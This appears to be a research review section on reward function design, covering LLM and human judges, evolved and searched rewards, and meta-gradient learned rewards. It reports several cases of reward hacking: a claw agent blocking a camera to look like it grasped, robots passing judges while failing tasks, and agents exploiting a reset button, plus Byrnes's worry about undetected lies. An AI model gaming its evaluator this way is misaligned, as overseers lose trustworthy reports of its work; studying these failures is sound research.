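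The researchers evaluated the final agents using limits on contact with other cars and time off the track, which they took from GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent. Experts had refined GT Sophy's rewards over a long time.

| Version | Agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
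| Five rewards per round, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

After four rounds of human comments, some agents were better than the experts' own, which is strong evidence that human judgement can replace a formula. The evidence for GPT-4.1's judgement is more mixed. When comparing two agents, it agreed with people's choices 74% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (79%). But without human comments, most of the final agents broke the limits, and the researchers could count those failures only because they had a separate measure of clean driving.

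In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model invent its own measure of success. The best of ten runs usually matched or beat the Eureka system, but the average run of either system did worse than the simulator's default reward. They picked the best run using measures that people had written, such as forward speed. Giving the system those measures during its search improved its results. With them, a simulated four-legged robot averaged a speed of 8.1, compared with 6.3 when the model invented the measure and 7.0 with the default reward.

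In *PCGRLLM* (2025), a language model writes rewards for agents that design game levels. Feedback raised results by 0.162 and 0.090 in two kinds of search when an outside formula scored the levels, but lowered them by 0.211 and 0.056 when the language model scored the levels itself.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra, in which the model builds the evaluator as well as the rewards. A person no longer has to write F, but someone still has to check whether the evaluator is right. In *RoboReward* (2026), a model that Google had trained for robotics gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on such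 a model's judgments. The agent's reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

A judge's mistakes become more common among an agent's failures as the agent improves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes robots that sometimes left an object hovering over a tray. Training removed many of these failures, but in a larger share of those that remained, the object was below the tray's rim, where the judge tended to miss the problem. The judge accepted 31% of hovers before training and 50% afterwards, although the training had not used its verdicts. The paper also reports that GPT-5.1 switched its verdict between failure and success on 15% of robot recordings when researchers replaced words in the instruction, and on 30% when they described the goal from a different perspective.

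Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated claw through one camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. A second camera would have shown what the claw was doing. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only if the judging model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold greatly reduced false positives in 40 recordings that people had labelled. Models that judge physical tasks will probably keep improving, because people can check the result, such as whether the monkey is on the towel, and correct the model's mistakes.

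There are fewer such checks for innate values. People may disagree about how much curiosity is good, and the effects of a given amount may take a lifetime to appear. A judge might approve of an agent that looks curious or kind for the length of a video, and the agent would then learn whatever produces that impression. Approval is also the wrong standard for modeling an animal. A language model could easily write a reward for the mouse in the three chambers, with terms for hunger and surprise. But if the mouse walks to the grain whether the weight on surprise is 0.1 or 0.5, a judge watching it has no reason to prefer either weight.

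## Searching for a reward function

A biologist might be able to choose between the two weights on surprise by breeding many mice with each and counting their offspring. A designer can run the same kind of test on copies of an artificial agent by giving them different reward functions, letting each copy learn for a lifetime, and keeping the reward function whose copies have the highest fitness. Eureka ran a search of this kind, with a language model proposing the candidates. Other searches start from random numbers or a grid of values, with much less information about what a sensible reward looks like.

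### Evaluations that agents inherit

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman let a simulated population do the searching. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The *action network* chose its moves and changed as the agent learned. The *evaluation network* turned what the agent sensed into a number e for how good its situation was, and this network stayed fixed for life. The reward was the change in that number from one step to the next:

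r = e(now) − e(one step ago)

Agents with enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited both networks with some mutations. Nobody specified that carnivores were bad, but a family whose evaluation network gave carnivores a high value would learn to approach them and probably die out.

The original report gave no code, learning rates or statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

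| Population | Average survival in steps |
| --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination did best, but it beat learning alone by only 60 steps. Evolution also changed the agents' initial action networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from better rewards. Replacing both networks with short lists of if-then rules raised survival to 1,277 steps, a larger gain than evolution produced.

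Batali and Grundy described similar simulations in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), and argued that an animal's system for evaluating its actions has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

### The best reward for a given learner

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. They start with a learning agent A, including its algorithm and all its settings, and a set R of reward functions that it could use. They also need a range of environments, each with a probability, and a fitness function F. If A learns from the reward function r in one of these environments, the result is a life history h, which contains everything the agent observed and did. The *optimal reward function* is the one with the highest average fitness:

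r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

E[ ] stands for the average over environments and over chance events within a life. There are two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares reward functions and needs at least one whole life to test each one. The inner search is the agent's learning during that life.

The set R has to include a reward for fitness itself, such as 1 per meal if fitness is the number of meals. The optimal reward therefore never does worse than this one on average. It does better only if some other reward leads the agent to more meals than rewarding meals does. Surprisingly, Singh and colleagues found such a reward in both of their experiments.

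The definition covers only behaviour an agent has to learn. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that it leaves out instincts that work without learning.

### A reward for opening boxes

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners contained a box, and these corners varied between environments but stayed the same throughout a life. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened a box, it was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat in that step or the food was lost. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of meals in 10,000 steps.

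The agent learned with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. A reward function gave it a number between −1 and 1 for each combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. The numbers could not depend on where the agent was. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of these reward functions. They compared the overall winner with the best reward that distinguished only between having just eaten and being hungry:

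| State | Overall winner | Best reward for eating alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

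The winning reward function rewards the agent for opening a box even if it doesn't eat. It also gives a larger reward for eating when the other box is already open, which encourages the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. This is the better strategy in most of the environments, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other one is usually shorter. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

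The effect was clearer in a second version, in which agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no reward function could raise fitness during that time. The winning reward function gave −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for every other hungry state, so hungry agents were penalized least when they opened boxes. The agents spent the first half of their lives learning to reach and open the boxes, and were ready when the food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

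Even the −0.005 for hunger matters, because it makes the agent explore. The agent's estimates start near zero, so any action it has tried soon looks slightly worse than one it hasn't. A reward of 0 for hunger has the same best policy but doesn't encourage exploration, and the overall winner beat reward functions that used it by a large margin.

### A worm that the agent could not see

The second experiment used a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it. The agent learned a model of the world and used it to plan, but the model was based only on what the agent currently sensed, so it could not represent that the agent had just checked a corridor and found it empty.

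The candidates combined two terms:

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action at once gives a c of 1 and a second term of 0, while returning to it after 20 steps gives 0.95. The search chose the two weights:

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms in 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
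| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model kept predicting worms where it had found one before. An agent that moved at random did far better. With the best weights, the agent received a reward of about 0.94 for an action it had not taken for 20 steps, more than six times the reward for eating a worm, and it ate by far the most worms.

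Potential-based shaping could not have produced this improvement, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and for an agent with this model, the best policy under a reward for eating was the one that got stuck. Shaping would also have prepared agents poorly for the late arrival of food in the boxes, because they might have unlearned its effects before any food appeared.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. The search favoured rewards for eating and for opening boxes because both led to more meals. Eating is only more directly connected to that result. In animals, even sex only predicts surviving descendants, though more directly than childhood play does.

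The experiments also suggest how evolution and learning could divide the work. The reward captured what was the same in every environment, such as the need to open a box before eating, while the agent learned what differed, such as where the boxes were. An agent's memory is also the same in every environment, so a reward can use it. This could explain why so many intrinsic rewards depend on what an animal has recently done or seen.

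Singh and colleagues used their own judgment to narrow the searches. They included the term for neglected actions because they expected it to help, so the search determined only its weight. They also had some experience with the boxes experiment before choosing which values to try in it. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) notes that trying every candidate doesn't scale, which is one reason researchers turned to gradient methods. Others have evolved whole formulas for intrinsic rewards in Atari games and simulated robots, according to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

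### Rewards that make up for a limitation

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when an agent's reward should differ from its designer's goal. They concluded that a different reward can help a limited agent, and that the best reward depends on the limitation.

They first returned to the three corridors but let the agent see the worm, so its only limitation was how many steps ahead it could plan. A worm could be up to eight steps away, and an agent that planned three steps ahead had no reason to prefer any direction until it got close to the worm. Adding the reward for neglected actions made such agents search systematically. In some cases this helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. The benefit was largest at intermediate planning depths. The reward made no difference to an agent that could plan eight steps ahead, which already behaved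 perfectly, or to one that didn't plan at all and so could not use any reward.

When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, an agent with the best reward found 74.5 worms per 1,000 steps, while an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked found 115.3. The reward made up for much, but not all, of the first agent's missing memory.

The next limitation required a very different reward. The agent was now in a grid with a dark room two cells wide, where it could not tell the two cells apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the reward, one for how wrong the model had recently been about a situation and one for rarely tried actions. Random slips cancelled out in the first term, so that term reflected a faulty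 model rather than noise. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for rarely tried actions and −0.963 for model error. With these weights, the agent learned to avoid the dark room and take the long way round.

In another grid a fan blew the agent away from the worm, which the model could not represent either. The best rewards in the two grids were similar, and each worked well in the other:

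| Reward | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, 0.05 and −1) | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best possible by the long way round | 90.3 | 82.6 |

These agents did well by avoiding what a prediction-error bonus would have drawn them to. Avoiding the dark room is sensible for an agent that can never learn to model it, but an agent that could learn would lose a shortcut by avoiding it.

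Sorg and colleagues suspect that an agent without limits would need no reward except the designer's own goal. The results of their planning experiment are consistent with this, though they didn't prove it. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution would have favored those who wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Because people don't, evolution favored those who also want food and sex.

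The best reward function also depends on how long the agent lives. Suppose a young animal misses 50 meals while exploring but then finds one extra meal every ten steps. It gains more meals than it missed only if it lives for more than 500 steps afterwards, so the best weight on exploration could be high in a long-lived species and zero in a short-lived one.

No list of drives, therefore, can be right for every agent. The corridor agent that could see the worm and plan eight steps ahead needed only a reward for eating. When it could not see the worm, it needed a strong attraction to neglected actions, and in the dark room it needed a strong aversion to its own errors. If some human drives make up for human limitations in a similar way, copying them into a machine that remembers and plans differently could do harm. Still, the weights for the dark room and the fan were nearly the same, which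 suggests that the same reward may be useful to agents with similar limitations.

### Prey that liked predators

In these experiments the designer chose the fitness function. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) used no fitness function. Its simulated prey and predators gained energy by eating and lost it by moving. They were more likely to die when their energy was low and more likely to reproduce when it was high. Each newborn inherited four reward weights, with mutations, for eating, moving, being close to prey and being close to a predator. It inherited no behaviour and had to learn from scratch with PPO.

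Kanagawa and Doya simulated the same world five times with different random seeds, for about 500 generations of prey each time. The weight on eating always became positive. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight on predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight, so they found it rewarding to be near a predator. These prey also had strongly positive weights on other prey, and staying in groups may have protected them well enough without fear.

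In the first run, the prey population split into two coexisting family lines after about 5 million steps. One formed larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply from predators. The solitary line came to outnumber the other between 8 and 9 million steps.

This is the kind of evidence Yang's claim about individual differences lacked. Different histories can't explain the result, because the inherited weights differed, even between members of one population. The result comes from a simulation with four weights, not from animals, but it shows that one environment can support opposite innate values.

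Other changes to the world also had effects that would have been hard to guess:

- When predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily, prey evolved more fear and a stronger attraction to each other.
- When food was scarcer, more prey evolved to avoid each other, probably because they found more food alone.
- In most runs with large-mouthed predators, the predators evolved a negative weight on eating. In a run where they died out, their weights on eating and on prey had been high, and the prey population had just collapsed.
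- When the researchers replaced the predators with pits that cost an agent 10 units of energy, the agents evolved an attraction to pits in all five runs where the population survived. Food tended to collect around the pits, and a fall did not always kill.

Anyone writing innate values by hand would have made pits unpleasant and meals pleasant. Some of these patterns are uncertain because Kanagawa and Doya left out the runs that ended in extinction, including 8 of the 13 runs in the world with the most food.

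If the other agents are evolving too, the best reward keeps changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each agent's behaviour affects the fitness of the others, so the evolution of rewards has no clear end point. A reward weight that suits prey now may be wrong once predators have adapted to it.

### Metoyer's search over twelve numbers

Metoyer's first paper showed that a hand-designed homeostatic reward failed when the agent could reset its own needs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer tested whether a search would find a better one. The search covered four needs, each relieved by a simple event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, for twelve numbers in total. As before, the reward was the fall in drive.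 A weight could be negative, in which case the event carried a penalty.

Metoyer tried 120 sets of numbers with CMA-ES, a method that moves its guesses towards whatever has worked so far, and another 120 chosen at random. Each set was used to train three PPO agents in DoorKey and three in UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box behind it. The score was the agents' success rate averaged over their whole training, so faster learners scored higher. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each method with ten new random seeds per task and kept the best of each three. The 1,560 training runs cost about $22 in computing.

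Retraining moved the three random candidates above the three CMA-ES candidates. The CMA-ES scores fell from 0.68–0.71 to 0.50–0.60, while the random scores rose from 0.51–0.61 to 0.62–0.63. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick lucky ones, which would explain the fall but not the rise. The random candidates may have risen because the new seeds happened to suit them. Three runs per task were too few to rank good rewards reliably.

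Metoyer had published the plan for the final tests before the search began. They used 20 new seeds per task and included a KeyCorridor task that the search had never used:

| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
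| Best from CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Hand-designed needs from the first paper | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.457, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone. This is good evidence that a searched reward can help in a task it was not selected for, though all three tasks involve doors and objects. Even with the searched reward, only 4 of the 20 agents reached a success rate of 90% by the end of training.

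The hand-designed reward did better on KeyCorridor, where all 20 of its agents reached that rate. For this task, Metoyer had chosen which events mattered, so the reward's need to grasp responded only to keys and its need to open only to the locked door. In UnlockPickup, where the same reward used general events, it scored 0.073, well below the searched reward's 0.349. Knowledge of the task therefore seems to have helped more than the 1,560 runs of search did, although the hand-designed reward also differed in that its need for doors refilled.

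That second difference may have mattered. The searched reward gave about 0.16 for the first pick-up in an episode, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first change to a door, and nothing for later ones. KeyCorridor has several doors, so an agent could use up the door reward on an unimportant one and have no further reason to try the locked one. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

The two search methods found quite different rewards that worked about equally well on the training tasks. The CMA-ES reward gave its largest weight to dropping things, while the reward found by random search slightly penalised it. Metoyer suggests that only four choices mattered much: a positive weight on picking things up, a positive weight on doors, and no refilling of either need. About one in 16 random candidates would get all four right, or seven or eight in 120. If Metoyer is right, most of the twelve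 numbers in a successful reward are little help in explaining its success. The same could be true of rewards found by evolution.

### The reset button again

Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward in DoorKey and let one of their actions reset all four needs to zero. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents with no extra reward had scored. The number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4.

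Metoyer had predicted this collapse. All four needs start at 0.5, so a reset at the first step gives a reward of 0.25 times the sum of the weights, which is 0.64 here. Because this reward is positive, Metoyer expected the agents to stop learning the task. Near the end of training, the agents again pressed the button less often than random choice would, on 7.9% of steps. They collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, compared with 0.592 for agents without the button. This small gain fits Metoyer's earlier explanation that the button harms learning by making the reward too easy to collect.

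None of the 1,560 runs had included a reset, so the search could not select against rewards with this weakness. Metoyer recommends including such exploits in the search and using tasks that differ more from one another. This should help against exploits the designer can foresee. Saccharin similarly exploits an evolved taste for sweetness, which was a good guide to food as long as almost everything sweet contained sugar.

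### When every candidate is bad

A search can find only the best reward function in the set it covers. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines a space of reward functions with 100 adjustable numbers in which every setting produces a dangerous AI. He calls this a "snake pit", and choosing among the settings more cleverly would not help. He thinks the spaces researchers now use have this problem because nearly all the rewards in them depend on the AI's behaviour and not on its thoughts, so no setting would punish a lie that nobody detects.

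Metoyer's reset exposed a problem that a better test could fix, unlike Byrnes's problem, which requires a better space of reward functions. Metoyer's space already contained some that would not have rewarded a reset at the start of an episode, namely all those whose weights add up to zero or less. The search did not select for them, and nobody knows whether any of them would also have helped with the tasks.

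One reader suggested to Byrnes that simulated societies could generate the rewards. Setting up a world in which agents must cooperate, then searching for rewards that make them do so, may be easier than writing a reward for kindness directly. Human social instincts give this idea some support, since they evolved without anyone writing them down.

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, prey evolved an attraction to other prey without a designer specifying it. But closeness to other prey was the only social term in the reward, so evolution could not have produced prey that cared whether another was in pain. A richer society would help only if the reward had inputs that could represent things like another animal's pain, which again raises the question of how a fixed mechanism can detect them. The prey also evolved to avoid each other when food was short. Selection in a society favours whatever traits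 spread, and these could include spite as well as sympathy.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes putting the social part directly into the reward. In one version, an agent is rewarded at each step for every related set of genes that is still alive, by an amount equal to how similar those genes are to its own. A living relative that shares half its genes would be worth 0.5 per step. Agents might learn complex ways of helping their relatives from this reward, but people would have written the formula, so the society would not have produced a new reward. The formula also gives an agent no reason to help anyone who doesn't share its genes.

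Byrnes sees a role for search, but only after theory has found a space that contains at least some good reward functions. Within that space, he agrees that the best weight for each innate drive would be very hard to predict without trial and error. People differ in how strong their drives are, and he expects that almost any drive causes serious psychological problems at either extreme. Programmers would have one advantage over evolution, because they could adjust the strength of each social drive directly.

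Even then, a good result in a simulation might not carry over to the real world. Byrnes's example is an AI that learns compassion among other AIs but is indifferent to humans. This would be like the failure of Metoyer's searched reward, because a society of only AIs can't be used to test how its members would treat people.

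## Learning a reward function by gradient and over many lifetimes

Metoyer used 1,560 training runs to search over twelve numbers. A neural network reward function can have many thousands, far too many to set by trying candidates one at a time. A *gradient* gives, for all the numbers at once, the direction in which a small change to each would improve the result, and the rate of improvement. To compute it here, a researcher has to work out how a small change in the reward changes what the agent learns, and how that changes the agent's success at its task.

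### Two nested loops

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used gradients to learn a reward function for agents that learn by *policy gradient*, which adjusts the numbers in the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Earlier gradient methods could learn rewards only for agents that planned with a model of the world.

The policy has parameters θ, and the intrinsic reward has parameters η. In the inner loop, the agent plays an episode and changes θ to increase the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward, where λ is a fixed weight. The outer loop then changes η so that the policy with updated parameters θ′ would earn more of the task reward alone. This method has the same aim as Singh and colleagues' optimal reward framework, but it doesn't need to run an agent for a whole lifetime to test each candidate reward function.

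If J is the task return that the updated policy can expect, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

The first factor is how much a change in the policy would have helped with the task. The second is how much the policy update would have changed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. Researchers call the product a *meta-gradient* because it passes through the learner's own update.

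Suppose the mouse is in the tunnel and makes a single choice. Stepping right leads to the grain and a task reward of 1, and stepping left ends the trial with 0. The policy has one number, θ, and the probability of stepping right is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a θ of 0 makes p 0.5. The intrinsic reward for stepping right is η, which starts at 0, and λ is 1. The mouse steps right. With an inner step size of 0.2, the policy update is

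θ′ = θ + 0.2 × (1 + η) × (1 − p) = 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

The factor 1 − p is the slope of log p. The probability of stepping right rises to 0.525. For the outer loop, the two slopes are

dθ′/dη = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

dJ/dθ′ = 0.525 × 0.475 ≈ 0.25

Their product is 0.025. With an outer step size of 4, η rises from 0 to 0.1, so the mouse will get a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 for its next step to the right.

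Here the intrinsic reward only strengthens a reward that the mouse already gets. It can do more when the task reward comes late, because the network can reward helpful steps as soon as the agent takes them.

A real agent doesn't know the slope of J and has to estimate it from experience. To save data, Zheng and colleagues' method reuses the episode the agent has just played and corrects for the change in the policy, so the mouse's step to the right would get a weight of 0.525/0.5 = 1.05. In the simplest version, an episode with no task reward gives a slope estimate of zero and leaves η unchanged.

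### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues added the method to A2C and tested it in 15 Atari games, where agents with the learned reward scored higher in every game. On a scale based on human scores, the gains ranged from 2% in Double Dunk to 189% in Up'n Down and were above 10% in nine games. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another setting in each game and reported the best results, while the plain A2C agents kept their default settings. This difference in tuning could alone explain some of the smallest gains. A constant bonus for every step survived did better than the learned reward in Space Invaders and Asterix.

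They also trained five simulated robots with PPO and delivered the task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of the robots and harmed the fifth, the four-legged Ant. They then removed the task reward from the inner loop, so the policy trained on the intrinsic reward alone. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, HalfCheetah did better, and Hopper did worse. The intrinsic reward evidently captured much of the useful information in the task reward, though the outer loop still needed the task reward throughout.

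These comparisons used the standard algorithms of 2018. They are good evidence that a meta-gradient can train a reward that takes game screens as input, but they provide little evidence about whether doing so would improve a current agent.

A more basic problem with the method as a model of innate values is that the reward network starts out random and changes along with the policy, so the agent has no useful intrinsic reward at birth.

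### A reward that outlasts the agent

In Zheng, Oh and colleagues' *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), the reward function is the only thing that passes from one life to the next. Each life begins with a new random policy and a new task, and lasts for many episodes. The agent learns its policy from the intrinsic reward alone. An outer loop adjusts the reward function to raise the *lifetime return*, which is the task reward over the whole life.

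The reward network has a memory. It receives everything that has happened in the agent's life so far, including the task rewards, so it can treat the same place differently before and after the agent has learned something there. The researchers trained one network for each of four grid worlds:

| World | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal that stays put for life | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight to it |
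| Random ABC | Three objects whose values stay fixed for life | Trying A and C once each, then choosing the better one, and avoiding B |
| Key-Box | The same values, but inside boxes that need a key | Fetching the key, then exploring the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the current favourite shortly before each swap |

In Empty Rooms, bonuses based on visit counts or on errors in Pathak's features kept agents exploring after they had found the goal. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, because every life it was trained on had only one goal.

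Random ABC shows why the reward has to be trained on the return from more than a single episode. A is worth anywhere from −1 to 1, and C from 0 to 0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object, so an agent that goes to A can't also go to C. A averages 0 and C averages 0.25, so A is the worse choice within one episode. But an agent that has tried both can choose the better one from then on and average about 0.40 per episode. Trying A once therefore loses 0.25 on average in that episode but gains about 0.15 in each of the 48 episodes that remain after both trials. When the researchers trained the reward to raise the return of each episode instead of the whole life, it did worse in all three worlds with objects. Removing the network's memory also hurt performance.

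In the world with swaps, the reward turned negative a few episodes before the values switched, while the agent's favourite object was still good. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted faster when the switch came. The same fixed mechanism was responding to the agent's age, but somebody watching could easily conclude that the agent had grown tired of the object.

The Key-Box world has more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box there, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. Like Singh and colleagues' best-performing reward, which was for opening boxes, the learned reward reflected something that was true in every lifetime, in this case that the agent must get the key before it can open a box.

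### Giving the reward to a different learner

Booth and colleagues found that handwritten rewards often work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Zheng and colleagues tested their learned reward on agents that differed from those used to train it. One test swapped the actions for left and right and those for up and down, another added four diagonal moves, and a third replaced the original actor-critic learner with Q-learning. The reward helped the new agents learn in all three tests.

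The researchers compared the learned reward with two methods that pass on a policy instead. RL² trains a network with memory to act well over a whole life, and MAML finds a starting policy that adapts after a few updates. When nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents could already get around the grid from the first step. After the actions were reversed, both methods did poorly. The learned reward still worked because it scored changes in the agent's situation, regardless of which action had produced them.

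This may explain why animals inherit rewards as well as behaviour. A reward for reaching food is still useful to an animal with longer legs than its parents, but a fixed sequence of muscle movements may not be. However, the evidence for transfer comes from a single 5 × 5 grid world, and all the learners faced the kind of task the reward was trained on.

### A search over small curiosity programs

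A reward function learned in one grid world can't run on a robot with different sensors. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, avoided this problem by searching for a short program to generate the reward. Its building blocks included neural networks, memories of past states and measures of difference, and each block adapted to the world's observations and actions. The outer loop searched over programs instead of using gradient descent, although the networks inside a program still learned by gradient descent during the agent's life.

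The researchers allowed at most seven operations per program. After they removed duplicates and programs that could minimise their error without using the input, about 52,000 remained. They tried half of these, mostly programs whose operations resembled those of earlier successes, and scored each by how many different cells a PPO agent visited in a simple grid world. The search took 13 days of GPU time.

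The best program, FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to guess the agent's latest action from the state that followed, then applies the network to the states before and after each step. The reward is the difference between the two guesses. Since the network learns to imitate the agent's habits, the reward is high when the agent moves between places where it usually takes different actions. For example, the agent would earn almost nothing for walking down a corridor but a lot for arriving at a wall where it normally turns.

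Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST. The other three were versions of a program so complicated that the researchers had trouble working out what it computed. They eventually linked it to cycle consistency, the idea from image generation that translating something and then translating it back should return the original.

A second search, in a game of landing a spacecraft on the moon, looked for a formula to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r. The best of 2,500 candidates was

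reward = ((1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r) / (1 + i)

Here t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. At birth the formula reduces to i, so the agent is purely curious. At the end of life, with i at 0.1 and r at 1, it gives 0.92, most of which comes from the task. The search found a weight on curiosity that declines with age, which no one had specified.

Programs that did well in the grid world usually also did well at landing the spacecraft and at Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself up. The researchers then gave the top 16 to two simulated robots:

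| Type of reward | Ant | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs from the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Published curiosity methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The ranges cover one standard deviation around the average. The programs clearly beat the constant and random rewards, and did about as well as human-designed methods. That is a strong result for programs chosen in a single grid world. But the search could not have found visit counts or learning progress, because the language could not express them.

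### Learning the whole update rule

Since 2020, much of the effort has moved from learning the reward to learning the algorithm that uses it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to determine how an agent updates its policy and predictions after each experience. The network learned only in toy environments but achieved what the researchers call "non-trivial performance" in Atari games.

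DeepMind later did this on a much larger scale. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a rule shared by a population of agents that each play a different game. The agents make predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the rule determines what they should predict. A meta-gradient then improves the rule. One version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on 103 games and other environments. In games that neither version had trained on, such as NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, DiscoRL beat the best existing algorithms or came close. Some of the predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards, and others anticipated how random the agent's own choices would soon be.

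An update rule of this kind can have some of the same effects as an intrinsic reward, such as keeping an agent's behaviour varied early in training. But it takes the reward as an input. DiscoRL's agents still learn from the game's score, and the rule determines only how they learn from it. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of specifying innate values, which is to determine what should be rewarding.

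In *GREMLIN* (2026), Gaspard repeated the procedure on a small budget with 16 games made from random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents with an untrained rule on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN, an algorithm from 2015, on all six human-designed games. DQN also beat the released Disco103 rule on four of those six. The test used small networks and 4 million steps per agent, whereas DeepMind's Atari tests used 200 million steps and large networks that took the screen image as input. A learned rule can therefore lose its advantage when the learner and the amount of experience change, much as handwritten rewards do.

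Using language models can take less computation. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over update rules written as ordinary programs, as Eureka searches over rewards.

### Learned rewards in practice

Learned rewards are common in one sense, because companies train language models with reward models fitted to human judgements of the output. But rewards that an outer loop learns from their effect on training still seem to be confined to research.

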